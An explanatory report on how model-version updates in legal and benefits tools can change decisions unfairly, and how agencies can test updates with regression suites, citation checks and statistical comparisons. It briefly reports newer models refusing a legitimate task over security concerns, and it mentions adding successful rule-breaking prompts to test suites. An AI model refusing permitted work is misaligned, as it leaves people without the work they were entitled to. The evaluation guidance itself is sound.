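Deployed tools could do better or worse. A caseworker may catch a wrong proposal, and a document search may supply a rule that the model would otherwise have missed. But an upgrade often changes more than the model. In the war-crimes study, GPT-4o could take in about 128,000 tokens, while the trial judgments averaged 229,000, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries. Several newer models could read the full documents, and some of these responded to whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically, which GPT-4o had not done. The researchers think the summaries had probably removed the subtle cues. Similarly, if a new version of the claims assistant's model can read the whole file, the tool builder may drop the summarising step, and the model would receive the daughter's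 letter for the first time. The proposal might then change from refusal to award even if the new version applies the law exactly as the old one did.

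## When does a model change treat like cases unequally?

A model change treats like cases unequally when two people with the same facts, under the same rule, get different decisions because the model version changed between their cases, and the agency has no good reason for the difference. Even if an update reduces the agency's mistakes, the agency can still owe an explanation to someone whose claim it denied on Tuesday but would have paid on Monday, before the update.

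### What the law makes of the principle

US federal courts can set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The D.C. Circuit (2007), an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, called treating like cases alike a "fundamental norm of administrative procedure". An agency that makes an exception for one applicant must do the same for a similar one or point to a relevant difference. In *Contractors Transport Corporation v. United States*, a federal commission had licensed one trucking company and refused a similar one. It had considered how well an existing carrier served the route only for the company it refused, and the court in that case found this arbitrary. Agencies may change their policies, but the Fifth Circuit, in an immigration case, required a reasoned explanation for any departure from settled policy.

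Judges often disagree about whether two cases are alike. Shrock (2023) discusses a ruling on energy regulation in which the majority and the dissent read the same earlier decisions differently. Finding like cases is easier when testing a model update, because staff can give the old and new versions the same file.

British law offers claimants less. In the *Gallaher* case of 2018, companies accused of fixing tobacco prices had settled with the competition authority. The authority had assured one of them that its settlement would no longer apply if another company won an appeal, which a judge called an "oral assurance unwisely given", according to Administrative Law Matters' *"Unfairness" in Administrative Law*. Other companies sought the same treatment and lost. The UK Supreme Court held that consistency is an aspect of rationality, so an agency should treat cases uniformly unless it has a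 valid reason not to, according to Carter in *Public and regulatory*. Unfairness alone is not a ground for judicial review, according to Goudie (2018) in *Administrative Law Principles*.

Equal treatment is a general principle of EU law in its own right. EU institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law, must not treat comparable situations differently without an objective justification. However, nobody can use the principle to claim a benefit that someone else received unlawfully.

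These cases concern decisions by officials, so applying them to a model update is an inference. They also fit model updates awkwardly, because often nobody at the agency intended to change anything.

### A change halfway through 1,000 claims

Suppose 1,000 people with similar circumstances claim the cooking allowance, and their files come up in random order. The claims assistant's model changes after file 500. The old version would have proposed denying 30 percent of the remaining 500 claims, and the new version proposes denying 36 percent.

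| Later 500 files | New version proposes grant | New version proposes denial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version would propose grant | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| Old version would propose denial | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 320 | 180 | 500 |

The 30 extra denials are the net result of 50 changed proposals, 40 to denial and 10 to grant. Some of these proposals might also have differed if the agency had run the old version twice.

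Assume for now that caseworkers follow every proposal. Who is wronged then depends on who qualified. Suppose specialists review the 50 flips and find that 30 of the 40 people newly denied did not qualify, while 8 of the 10 newly granted did. The new version has corrected 38 mistakes and introduced 12 new ones, so its accuracy is 5.2 percentage points higher.

The ten people who qualified and lost out have the strongest complaint, because the law entitles them to the money and they would have received it if their files had come up earlier. The 30 who did not qualify were not entitled to the money. They can object only that the agency is paying earlier claimants just like them, and neither *Gallaher* nor the EU principle offers much support for that objection.

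The new version would also have treated some people in the first half better. If the two halves are alike, it would have turned about ten of the early denials into grants, and about eight of those people qualify. They have no reason to suspect this. Greater accuracy is a good reason to switch, but it is also evidence that the agency wrongly turned some people down before the switch.

Claimants cannot discover any of this because each sees only one decision. A manager could compare the denial rates of the two halves, but with 500 files in each, a six-point gap barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. Identifying the 50 requires running both versions on the same files, which is possible only while the vendor still serves the old version.

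*Edwin Lamb Hooper v. National Transportation Safety Board* shows that proof of unequal treatment can depend on an agency's candour. The board had a policy of dismissing appeals when a brief arrived late without good cause. It admitted in court that its general counsel had sometimes accepted such briefs, a practice its published decisions did not reveal. The court held that this uneven enforcement was arbitrary.

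### Is the switch arbitrary?

The switch is arguably arbitrary because the date on which a vendor changes a model has nothing to do with whether someone can cook a meal. The statute, the ruling and the facts are the same, and nobody with legal authority has decided to be stricter. An agency cannot give a reasoned explanation for a change it did not know about, and US courts generally judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

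The unequal-treatment argument is strongest against silent updates. An agency that tested the new version, found it more accurate and recorded that finding has a reason a court could accept. The vendor's retirement of the old version is a weaker reason, because it explains why the agency switched but not why a claimant assessed after the switch fails under an unchanged rule.

One reply is that human decision-makers already vary far more than this. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) compares US immigration judges who decided at least 100 asylum cases in the six years to September 2024. In San Francisco, one judge denied 1.3 percent of applications and another denied 91.6 percent. Courts say they assign cases randomly, so judges in the same court should get similar mixes of strong and weak claims, although specialised dockets complicate the comparison.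 *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Schrag and Ramji-Nogales, 2007) had already found large disparities in data that included 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Stephen Legomsky published a response titled "Learning to Live with Unequal Justice".

Few people defend the ninety-percentage-point gap that makes a six-point gap look small. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016), the US Attorney General ordered a review in August 2006, after TRAC's first report. Disparities did seem to shrink while the effort lasted.

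A simultaneous shift also changes the total more than scattered variation does. Suppose 50 caseworkers share the 500 later files, and each independently becomes harsher or more lenient, typically by six percentage points. Most of these changes cancel out, so the overall denial rate typically moves by about 0.85 points (6 ÷ √50), or roughly four files. If one model drafts every proposal and caseworkers follow it, all 50 can become six points harsher together, which adds 30 denials and leaves no colleague with different results that might raise suspicion. The harm may also fall on one kind of claimant, as it would have with GPT-4.1, which got every Wyoming case wrong.

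On the other hand, a shared model can make the caseworkers more consistent with each other. The agency can also rerun 500 files on an old version of the model, but it can't repeat an immigration judge's decisions under the same conditions. This makes a shift across a whole caseload easier to repair once someone notices it, though it is more dangerous until then.

Another reply is that the law changes too, and a person who applies the day after a reform has no complaint about missing the old rule. The Dutch government treats updates to AERIUS Calculator this way. Applicants must use this program to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit on protected nature, and the state prescribes a new version each October. RIVM, the institute that publishes it, explains that the same project can get a different result because inputs such as vehicle emissions and habitat maps change.

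Provincie Groningen's *Juridische notitie rode hexagonen Marconi Delfzijl* (2024) describes an area that was exempt from nitrogen permits until October 1, 2024, because it lay more than 25 kilometres from any overburdened habitat. AERIUS 2024 became mandatory that day, which probably explains why the exemption ended.

Ministerie van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur's *Wijziging van de Omgevingsregeling in verband met jaarlijkse update van de AERIUS-applicaties* contains the draft rules for the 2026 version. They require a new calculation for every pending application from October 6, 2026, but do not affect permits that are final, under appeal or still open to appeal. The ministry reasons that a new permit must reflect the latest science, while a judge reviewing an existing permit applies the law as it stood at the time of the decision.

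Two identical farms can thus get different answers a week apart if AERIUS is updated in between. But a minister signs the change, the official gazette publishes it, and users know to expect it on the first Tuesday of October. A vendor's update has no such authority. Even for AERIUS, publication was not enough. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) reports that the highest Dutch administrative court warned in 2017 that people could not check partly automated decisions without knowing the choices, data and assumptions behind them.

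Flipped proposals can affect claimants even though a human makes the final decision. They would not if caseworkers judged every file afresh, but nothing marks a flipped file as unusual, and the reasons given may look sound, as they did to the legal expert who read contradictory answers from the same model. The caseworker may also be reading a summary that omits the daughter's letter. If caseworkers overrule half of the 40 new proposals to deny, 20 people still lose an allowance they would have had. An agency can measure how much the flips change final decisions by giving the same files to two groups of caseworkers, one with the old proposals and one with the new.

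### Breath tests and DNA evidence

Courts have dealt with version changes in ordinary software. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) concerned the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing device whose reading could by itself prove drunk driving at 0.08 percent blood alcohol. The device measures each of two breath samples in two ways and requires a third sample if the four readings are too far apart. For averages below 0.10, version 3.8 of its software allowed a gap of 0.01 between the highest and lowest readings. A lower court misdescribed this tolerance, and the state had the manufacturer, Draeger, reprogram the device to match the court's description. Version 3.11 accepted readings up to 0.01 on either side of the average, a range twice as wide.

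Suppose a driver's readings are 0.080, 0.081, 0.091 and 0.092. They span 0.012, so version 3.8 would have required another sample. Their average is 0.086, so version 3.11 would have accepted them all and reported the lowest, 0.08, which is enough to convict.

The state argued that the wider tolerance had not affected any defendant's substantive rights. The court disagreed, because the change had deprived some drivers of a third test that might have cleared them. It ordered recalculation of the results in pending cases and barred the use of reports that failed the stricter tolerance as proof of a reading over the limit. It also required future printouts to show the software version. The recalculation needed only arithmetic, because the printouts already listed every reading. A benefits agency has no such formula, so it would have to run the model again.

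Correcting the software was harder. Draeger wrote a new version, but it would have made the state's database of test results unusable. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2013) therefore let the state keep version 3.11 and correct its results with worksheets. Draeger later discontinued the device, and drivers challenged its replacement. According to the court's *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025), the parties spent much of the next two and a half years disputing who would pay for defence experts. The driver whose case the court had taken up then withdrew her challenge, and the court never ruled on whether the new device was reliable. Few benefit claimants could afford to begin such a challenge.

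DNA laboratories have rerun cases on a larger scale. The program STRmix calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to a sample than if the suspect did not. In December 2014, a Queensland laboratory reported a case that exposed a coding error in versions before 2.0.6. According to STRmix (2016), South Australia's laboratory found that 15 of about 17,000 calculations met the conditions for the error. It recalculated them and reissued five statements to correct six ratios. All six moved in the defendant's favour, including one that fell from about 13 million to about 500,000.

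These are the developer's own figures, and some of the difference comes from the program's random sampling. The laboratory also knew exactly what triggered the error, so it could narrow 17,000 calculations to 15. Nobody has a list of what triggers a language model's errors. Corrected errors can also return. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* includes one that programmers fixed and then accidentally brought back in a later version.

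### Remedies for the people affected

An agency can avoid some of the problem by changing versions between cohorts of claims. It might finish every claim filed by March 31 on the old version and use the new one for claims filed from April 1. People in the same cohort then get the same version, regardless of when their claims are processed. The two cohorts still get different versions, so the cutoff is easiest to defend if it matches one already in law, such as the start of a benefit year. This approach requires the vendor to keep the old version running until the last claim in the earlier cohort is finished.

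Waiting to update is harder to justify if the agency knows the old version is worse. In its explanation on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government gives this as a reason for updating AERIUS, since opponents could easily challenge a permit based on outdated figures.

If the switch has already happened, the agency can run both versions on the later 500 files, several times each to allow for noise. A caseworker who hasn't seen either version's proposal can then decide the 50 files on which they differ. For the earlier 500 files, the agency can run the new version on the roughly 150 denials and reopen the ten or so that come out as grants. Rerunning the early grants too would find about 40 more changes, all from grant to denial. But the agency need not take money back from people who answered honestly, and many legal systems limit its power to do so.

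Claimants can ask for a review only if they know about the change. The court in *Chun* required notice specific enough to identify each software revision, and said a generic announcement would not be enough. For the claims assistant, a useful notice would give the date of the switch, both version names and the kinds of claim affected, such as those involving spoken help.

To send it, the agency must know which version handled each file. The New Jersey Supreme Court faced a similar problem in a 2024 case about drivers affected by an officer's misconduct in calibrating Alcotest breath testers. The parties disagreed about the availability of a 180-page spreadsheet listing every Alcotest calibration in the state from 2008 to 2016. An agency that never recorded its model versions would have no comparable list.

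## How is a regression suite for a legal tool built?

A regression suite lets an agency see which decisions a new model version would change before switching to it. To build one, staff list what the tool does and the worst errors it could make, collect real cases, and have lawyers decide which answers are acceptable. They then sort the cases into groups, withhold some from the vendor, and leave the set unchanged until the law changes.

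Most of the research behind these steps comes from outside law, as do the coding trial by Chishti and colleagues and the toxicity tests by Ma and colleagues. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) and *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) deal with code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) draws on a help assistant for clinical research software. An agency can use the methods from this research, but it can't assume that a legal tool will fail at the same rates.

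### From a list of tasks to a frozen suite

The claims assistant summarises files, proposes an award or a refusal, cites rules and rulings, and works out deadlines. For each task, staff write down the errors that would hurt a claimant most. A review deadline that is a day too late is worse than one that is a day too early, because the claimant could lose the right to a review instead of just being rushed. Zhou's six categories of risk can serve as a checklist: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. The first category includes leaving out a fact that a competent expert would consider necessary, so a summary that omits the daughter's letter is wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

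Staff then turn the list into rules with thresholds, which Chishti and colleagues call production contracts. In their example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95 percent of its tests, but every output must have the right format and none may break a security rule. An agency could likewise accept an occasional clumsy summary but no invented rulings. It takes many test cases, however, to show that an error is rare.

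Closed files make good test cases because they contain the gaps, duplicates and bad scans of real paperwork. But the recorded outcome may be wrong, so a lawyer has to review each file. Files that went to appeal come with a tribunal's reasons, but a suite made only of those would contain few of the plain claims that make up most of the work. Staff should also add every past failure they know of. Zhou suggests that testers also search for prompts that make the tool break its rules and add the successful ones as permanent test cases. Staff replace real names and record numbers with fictitious ones, which also makes it easy to notice if the tool reveals the fictitious ones where it shouldn't.

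Someone else's test cases are a poor substitute for a court's or agency's own. When Ma and colleagues moved from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, accuracy on toxicity tests rose by an average of about 12 percentage points for general online comments and fell by about 17 for discussions between programmers.

Lawyers next decide what counts as an acceptable answer. For *VLAIR*, Vals AI's comparison of legal research tools published in October 2025, for example, law firms contributed 200 questions, each with a minimum correct answer, the sources they expected and other signs of correctness. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing which product produced it, and a third checked every score of zero. The scorers could depart from the reference answer if they thought it was incomplete.

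An agency should have two lawyers answer each case separately before they compare answers. Experts disagree even on narrow questions. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), three legal analysts judged whether citations supported the sentences they followed, and all three agreed on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. If the agency's lawyers disagree because the law leaves room for discretion, the suite can accept both outcomes. The answer key can also be wrong. Vals AI found two questions that named the wrong jurisdiction. It found one of them too late to rerun, although the lawyers and three of the four products had identified that error. Someone should therefore recheck the key when both versions of a tool fail the same case.

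Staff also sort the cases into groups, as Ma and colleagues recommended. Newer evidence for this comes from Muse and colleagues, who compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 on 500 programming problems. The share solved rose from 71.4 to 76.8 percent, but 7 of 52 groups got worse. In another trial, they kept the model and changed its instructions, which raised the share solved from 37.8 to 62.4 percent but made 12 of 60 groups worse. Some of these declines may be noise, because the smallest groups had five problems and the researchers counted any rise in failures as a regression.

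Muse and colleagues automatically group problems that the old version handled in a similar way and with similar success. They then run a few problems from each group on the new version to decide which groups to test in full first. This saves money when runs are expensive. For a court or benefits agency, however, the groups should follow the law, because people under the same rule are entitled to the same treatment. GPT-4.1's failure in every Wyoming case is obvious only if someone has grouped the cases by state. The claims agency might have groups for spoken help, physical help, backdated claims and files with handwritten evidence, and a case can belong to more than one.

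The agency can share some test cases with the vendor to help it fix problems, and keep the rest hidden. Vals AI did not show its questions to any vendor in advance, so that none could tune a product to them. If a new version improves on the shared cases but not on the hidden ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the test. Running a hidden case still sends its text, though not the answer key, to the vendor's servers, so the contract has to forbid the vendor from training on the test cases.

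Once the lawyers have approved the cases, answers and scoring rules, nobody edits them between the runs on the old and new versions. Zhou recommends running the frozen suite whenever the model, the instructions or the ranking of search results changes, and after major updates to the document collection. The comparison flags broken conditions, such as a missing fact or a weaker refusal, but not harmless differences in wording.

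Each case also needs a label giving the dates it concerns and the authorities its answer depends on. After the September 2024 ruling on spoken help, a lawyer could use these labels to find every case about preparing meals, change the answers, and decide whether the ruling also governs claims for earlier months. Staff should then run the revised suite on the version already in use. If they run it only on a new version, they cannot tell whether the new model or the revised answer key changed the scores.

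### Four checks on every citation

A citation can name a real case and still mislead the reader, so the suite needs separate scores for whether the authority exists, is good law and supports the proposition, and whether any quotation is accurate.

A program can check existence by looking the citation up. According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, the nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. The program should also compare the name. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That volume and page exist, but they contain *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

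A failed lookup doesn't prove that a model invented the case. One study's test set included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a checker, flagged 65.9 percent of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent. In a regression suite, lawyers can list the expected authorities in advance, so a person needs to look up only those that aren't on the list.

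To check whether a case is still good law, staff need a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. Most citators require a paid subscription. Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it against examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. The date also matters, because a repealed rule can be the right authority for a backdated claim.

Quotations are easier to check because a program can search the decision for the exact words, allowing for brackets and omissions. Verma reproduces a court filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quotes a sentence that appears nowhere in the decision.

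An accurately quoted case may not support the proposition it's cited for, and a brief can contain false propositions without quoting anything. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. The corrected version would have passed a quotation check because it dropped the quotation marks around invented passages, but it kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

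Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, offer a useful way to score support by labelling each claim about a decision as supported, refuted or not found. Their 3,396 claims concern decisions of New York's highest court, and they generated the false ones by, for example, reversing an outcome or adding a plausible detail that the decision does not contain. The best models labelled 97 percent of the claims correctly, but models still accepted some unsupported claims even when given the full decision, and they were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. A legal suite should count "not found" as a failure, just like "refuted", because in both cases a caseworker who relies on the citation has no authority for their own decision.

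### Reasoning, refusals, deadlines and paired files

To test reasoning, the suite should record the outcome, the issues the tool found and the rule it applied. If the assistant refuses the allowance because it missed the daughter's letter, the fault is probably in how it reads or summarises files. If it mentions the letter but treats spoken help as irrelevant, the fault may be in the document search or the instructions. It might also propose an award because it misreads the evidence as showing that the daughter does the cooking. The outcome would be right, but the same misreading could give another claimant the wrong one.

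Testers have to write the list of issues before the test, because omissions are hard to notice in fluent text. Hicks describes research by the legal software company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these faults can look like ordinary legal writing.

A combined score can hide these failures. Vals AI gives accuracy half the weight, the quality of sources 40 percent, and clarity and suitability for sharing 10 percent. An entirely wrong answer with excellent sources that reads well could therefore score 50 out of 100. That may be acceptable for ranking products, but an agency deciding on an update should set a separate minimum for each part. Abbassi and colleagues also needed separate scores when they tested code, and found that GPT-4o was up to 50 percent worse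 than the older GPT-3.5-turbo on missing imports, the references to outside code that a program needs to run.

To test refusals, Zhou proposes a set of requests that the tool should decline or redirect, such as a request for medical advice in a tool meant only for paperwork. Searching for phrases like "I cannot help" is a weak check, since an answer can begin with an apology and then give the advice anyway. The suite also needs difficult but legitimate requests that the tool should answer. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty data on one task because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 completed it. Demir and Canbaz left out decisions that triggered a model's safety filters, including some with detailed descriptions of sexual violence or homicide. A criminal court should include such files in its suite, because a stricter filter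 could leave a judge without a summary in the most serious cases.

Each deadline has one correct date, which an ordinary program can calculate. The test cases should include weekends, public holidays, leap years and letters that arrived late. Staff should count dates that are too late separately from dates that are too early, because the two errors cause different harm.

Zhou recommends testing for discrimination with pairs of prompts that differ only in a characteristic such as age, gender or ethnicity. The characteristic must be legally irrelevant, so age would not work for a benefit that depends on age. Staff compare the proposed outcomes and the completeness of the summaries, since an assistant could propose the same result for two people while leaving out more of one person's evidence. They run each file several times on both versions of the model to see whether the update has widened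 any gap by more than the noise floor.

### Three sample test cases

Suppose a claimant in the invented benefits system can ask for a review within 30 days after the decision letter arrives. If the last day falls on a weekend, the deadline moves to the next working day.

| Test case | What the assistant receives | Pass conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken help | A claim for November 2024, two medical reports and the letter from the claimant's daughter | Proposes an award; says that the daughter talks her mother through each step; applies the September 2024 ruling; cites it in a way that passes all four checks |
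| Review deadline | A decision letter that arrived on Friday, October 2, 2026, and a question about the last day to ask for a review | Answers Monday, November 2, 2026; explains both the 30-day rule and the weekend rule; any later date counts as a critical failure |
| Paired files | Two copies of a spoken-help file, identical except that the claimants' names suggest different ethnic backgrounds, each run several times | Proposes an award equally often for both, within the noise floor; mentions the daughter's letter equally often in both summaries |

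The spoken-help case needs a companion file in which the daughter only sits with her mother in the kitchen and the assistant should instead propose a refusal. Without it, a version that awarded the allowance to everyone would pass. In the deadline case, the thirtieth day is Sunday, November 1, so a tool that ignores the weekend rule gives a wrong date that looks plausible. The agency would need many pairs of files like the ones here before it could say that a version treats the two groups differently.

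### The trouble with using a model as grader

Lawyers cannot read thousands of answers for every update, so many developers have another language model grade them. The grader makes mistakes too, and its vendor may update it.

Verma tested how well fourteen model configurations judge whether a citation supports a proposition. The models easily detected when the cited case had been replaced with one from an unrelated document. In a harder test, Verma kept the case but changed the page number, and the models caught only 37 to 61 percent of these errors on court opinions. They missed the rest because the wrong page dealt with the right topic. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5 and raised more false alarms.

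Suppose 100 of a tool's 1,000 citations point to the wrong page, a true error rate of 10 percent. The table uses Verma's results for court opinions to show what four graders would report.

| Grader | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 48.5% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9% | 12.8% | 16.3% |
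| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 7.3% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, for example, the suite would flag about 48 of the 100 wrong citations and 115 of the 900 correct ones, for a total of 163. If the agency switched the grader to Claude Opus 4.6 between two runs, the tool's measured errors would fall by more than half even though the tool had not changed. Most of the drop would come from fewer false alarms, but the new grader would also miss more real errors. Verma created the errors artificially, and the analysts disagreed with 12 to 16 percent of the labels, so the figures would differ in practice.

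Changing the grader's instructions has a similar effect. When Verma told the models to verify support on the cited page, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but also flagged more of the correct citations.

Search tools help the grader, but not enough to replace a lawyer. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to legal databases found 84.4 percent of the planted errors, but only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 62.8 percent of the errors, and 76.1 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong.

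An agency can limit the problem by using ordinary programs to check dates, quotations and whether cases exist, and using the model grader only for the rest. It should pin the grader to a dated version, fix its instructions, and have it grade the old and new answers together. If the agency saves all the answers, it can regrade the old ones when the vendor retires that version of the grader. Lawyers should still grade a sample without knowing which version wrote each answer, because an unchanged grader might pass more bad answers if the new version writes more persuasively.

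### Legal accuracy testing in 2025 and 2026

Public benchmarks can help an agency choose which models to test, but they cannot replace its own suite. The best-known early results come from a 2024 Stanford study, which found that legal research tools made frequent errors even when they searched a legal database before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the error rate as 17 to 33 percent. Vendors have since changed those products, so the figures are not estimates for any current tool.

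Vals AI collected its responses in July 2025. Three legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, compared with 69 percent for lawyers working without generative AI. The legal products averaged 80 percent for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for their sources. Scores on questions involving more than one jurisdiction averaged 14 points lower than scores on the rest. The lawyers' result partly reflects their shorter answers, which may have left out points the answer key required.

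The comparison covers only vendors that agreed to it. According to Legal Tech Monitor (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI allows such withdrawals and has at least one customer among the participants. Thomson Reuters runs its own benchmark, and *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys reviewed the company's product on 50 complex tasks. A court would want to repeat such a test itself before relying on the result.

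A score from one month is weak evidence of how a model will perform after the next update. To measure change across updates, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The early GPT-3.5 models produced false citations about 25 percent of the time. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also included more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

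These prompts tested chatbots, and a deployed system that searches documents may do much better. Without a search, even the best of the 21 models tested in *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling or completing citations. The suite should therefore include a case in which the search finds nothing, to check whether the assistant reports this or cites something from memory.

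Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about filings and other documents that contain AI-generated falsehoods. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026). In Britain, a separate tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

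This growth doesn't show that models are getting worse, because more people use AI, courts look for false citations more often, and nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text without errors. The database is more useful as a source of test cases, because Charlotin labels whether each error was an invented authority, a false quotation or a misrepresentation. Several entries concern the people who decide cases. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities, and Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

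## How many test cases does it take to approve an update?

An agency needs about 690 test cases to show that a new model version is at most three percentage points less accurate than the old one, assuming the two versions disagree on a tenth of the cases. A handful of cases can reveal a collapse like GPT-4.1's on the Wyoming rule, but ruling out a rare, serious error can take thousands.

### Counting flips

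Suppose staff run 400 cases through the old and new versions of the claims assistant, and lawyers mark every proposal right or wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

Both versions are 90 percent accurate, yet 40 of the 400 claimants would get a different proposal. If N is the number of cases, b the number of negative flips (right to wrong) and c the number of positive flips (wrong to right), then

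flip rate = (b + c) / N = 40 / 400 = 10 percent

negative flip rate = b / N = 20 / 400 = 5 percent

change in accuracy = (c − b) / N = 0

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate this way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right, which here gives 20 / 360, or 5.6 percent. An agency that gets a negative flip rate from a vendor should ask which definition the vendor used.

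In practice, flips can cancel out almost completely. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave 900 public test questions to three OpenAI models, 50 times each. In a comparison of one randomly chosen run each from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 instruction-following prompts, 32 answers went from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong.

### Testing whether the new version is worse

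Now suppose the 40 flips split into 28 negative and 12 positive, so accuracy falls by four points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain the split. It ignores the 360 cases on which the versions agree, because they favour neither version. If the versions were equally accurate, each flip would be like a coin toss, and about 20 would go each way. The test statistic, χ² (chi-squared), measures the distance from an even split:

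χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 6.4

The p-value is about 0.01, meaning two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a hundred tests.

When there are few flips, staff should calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does this below 25 flips. A drastic failure can be detected with few cases. If the old version gets six Wyoming cases right and the new one gets all six wrong, p is 0.03. If the same happens with ten cases, p is 0.002.

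### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose instead that 24 flips are negative and 16 positive, so the new version scores two points lower. McNemar's test gives χ² = 1.6 and p = 0.21, so the agency could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data are compatible with a true loss of up to 4.6 points. If an agency approves every update that shows no significant loss, testing fewer cases makes approval easier.

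Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67 percent of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The agency first sets a margin, δ, which is the largest loss of accuracy it will tolerate. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much until the data show otherwise. It approves the version only if

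(c − b) / N − 1.645 × SE > −δ

SE, the standard error, measures how much the accuracy difference would typically vary from one sample of cases to another. When the flips are roughly balanced, it is about √(flip rate / N), or 1.6 points here. With the factor 1.645, a version that is worse by the full margin has at most a 5 percent chance of being approved. With a three-point margin, 20 flips each way would pass because the lower limit is −2.6 points, but the 24–16 split would fail.

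The agency also wants a good chance of approving a version that deserves it. The number of cases this takes follows from a formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted here to a one-sided test:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × f / δ²

Here f is the flip rate, z₁ = 1.645 sets the error rate at 5 percent, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of approving a version exactly as accurate as the old one. With f = 0.10 and a margin of δ = 0.03, N is about 690. Halving the margin quadruples N.

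| Flip rate | 1-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,090 cases | 340 cases | 125 cases |
| 10% | 6,180 cases | 690 cases | 250 cases |
| 20% | 12,370 cases | 1,370 cases | 495 cases |

With a three-point margin and a 10 percent flip rate, the agency needs about 250 cases if the new version is really two points better, and about 1,545 if it is one point worse, which is still within the margin.

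The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten rewordings of one claimant's file are not independent, because a model version that misreads one will probably misread the others. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error, which would require nine times as many cases for the same precision. The free software library *evalci* (2026) can make paired comparisons that account for related cases.

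### Measuring the noise floor

Staff measure the noise floor by running the old version twice on the whole suite and counting the disagreements. If the two runs disagree on 24 of 400 cases, or 6 percent, most of the 10 percent flip rate between the old and new versions could be noise. But staff cannot tell from two runs which flips the update caused.

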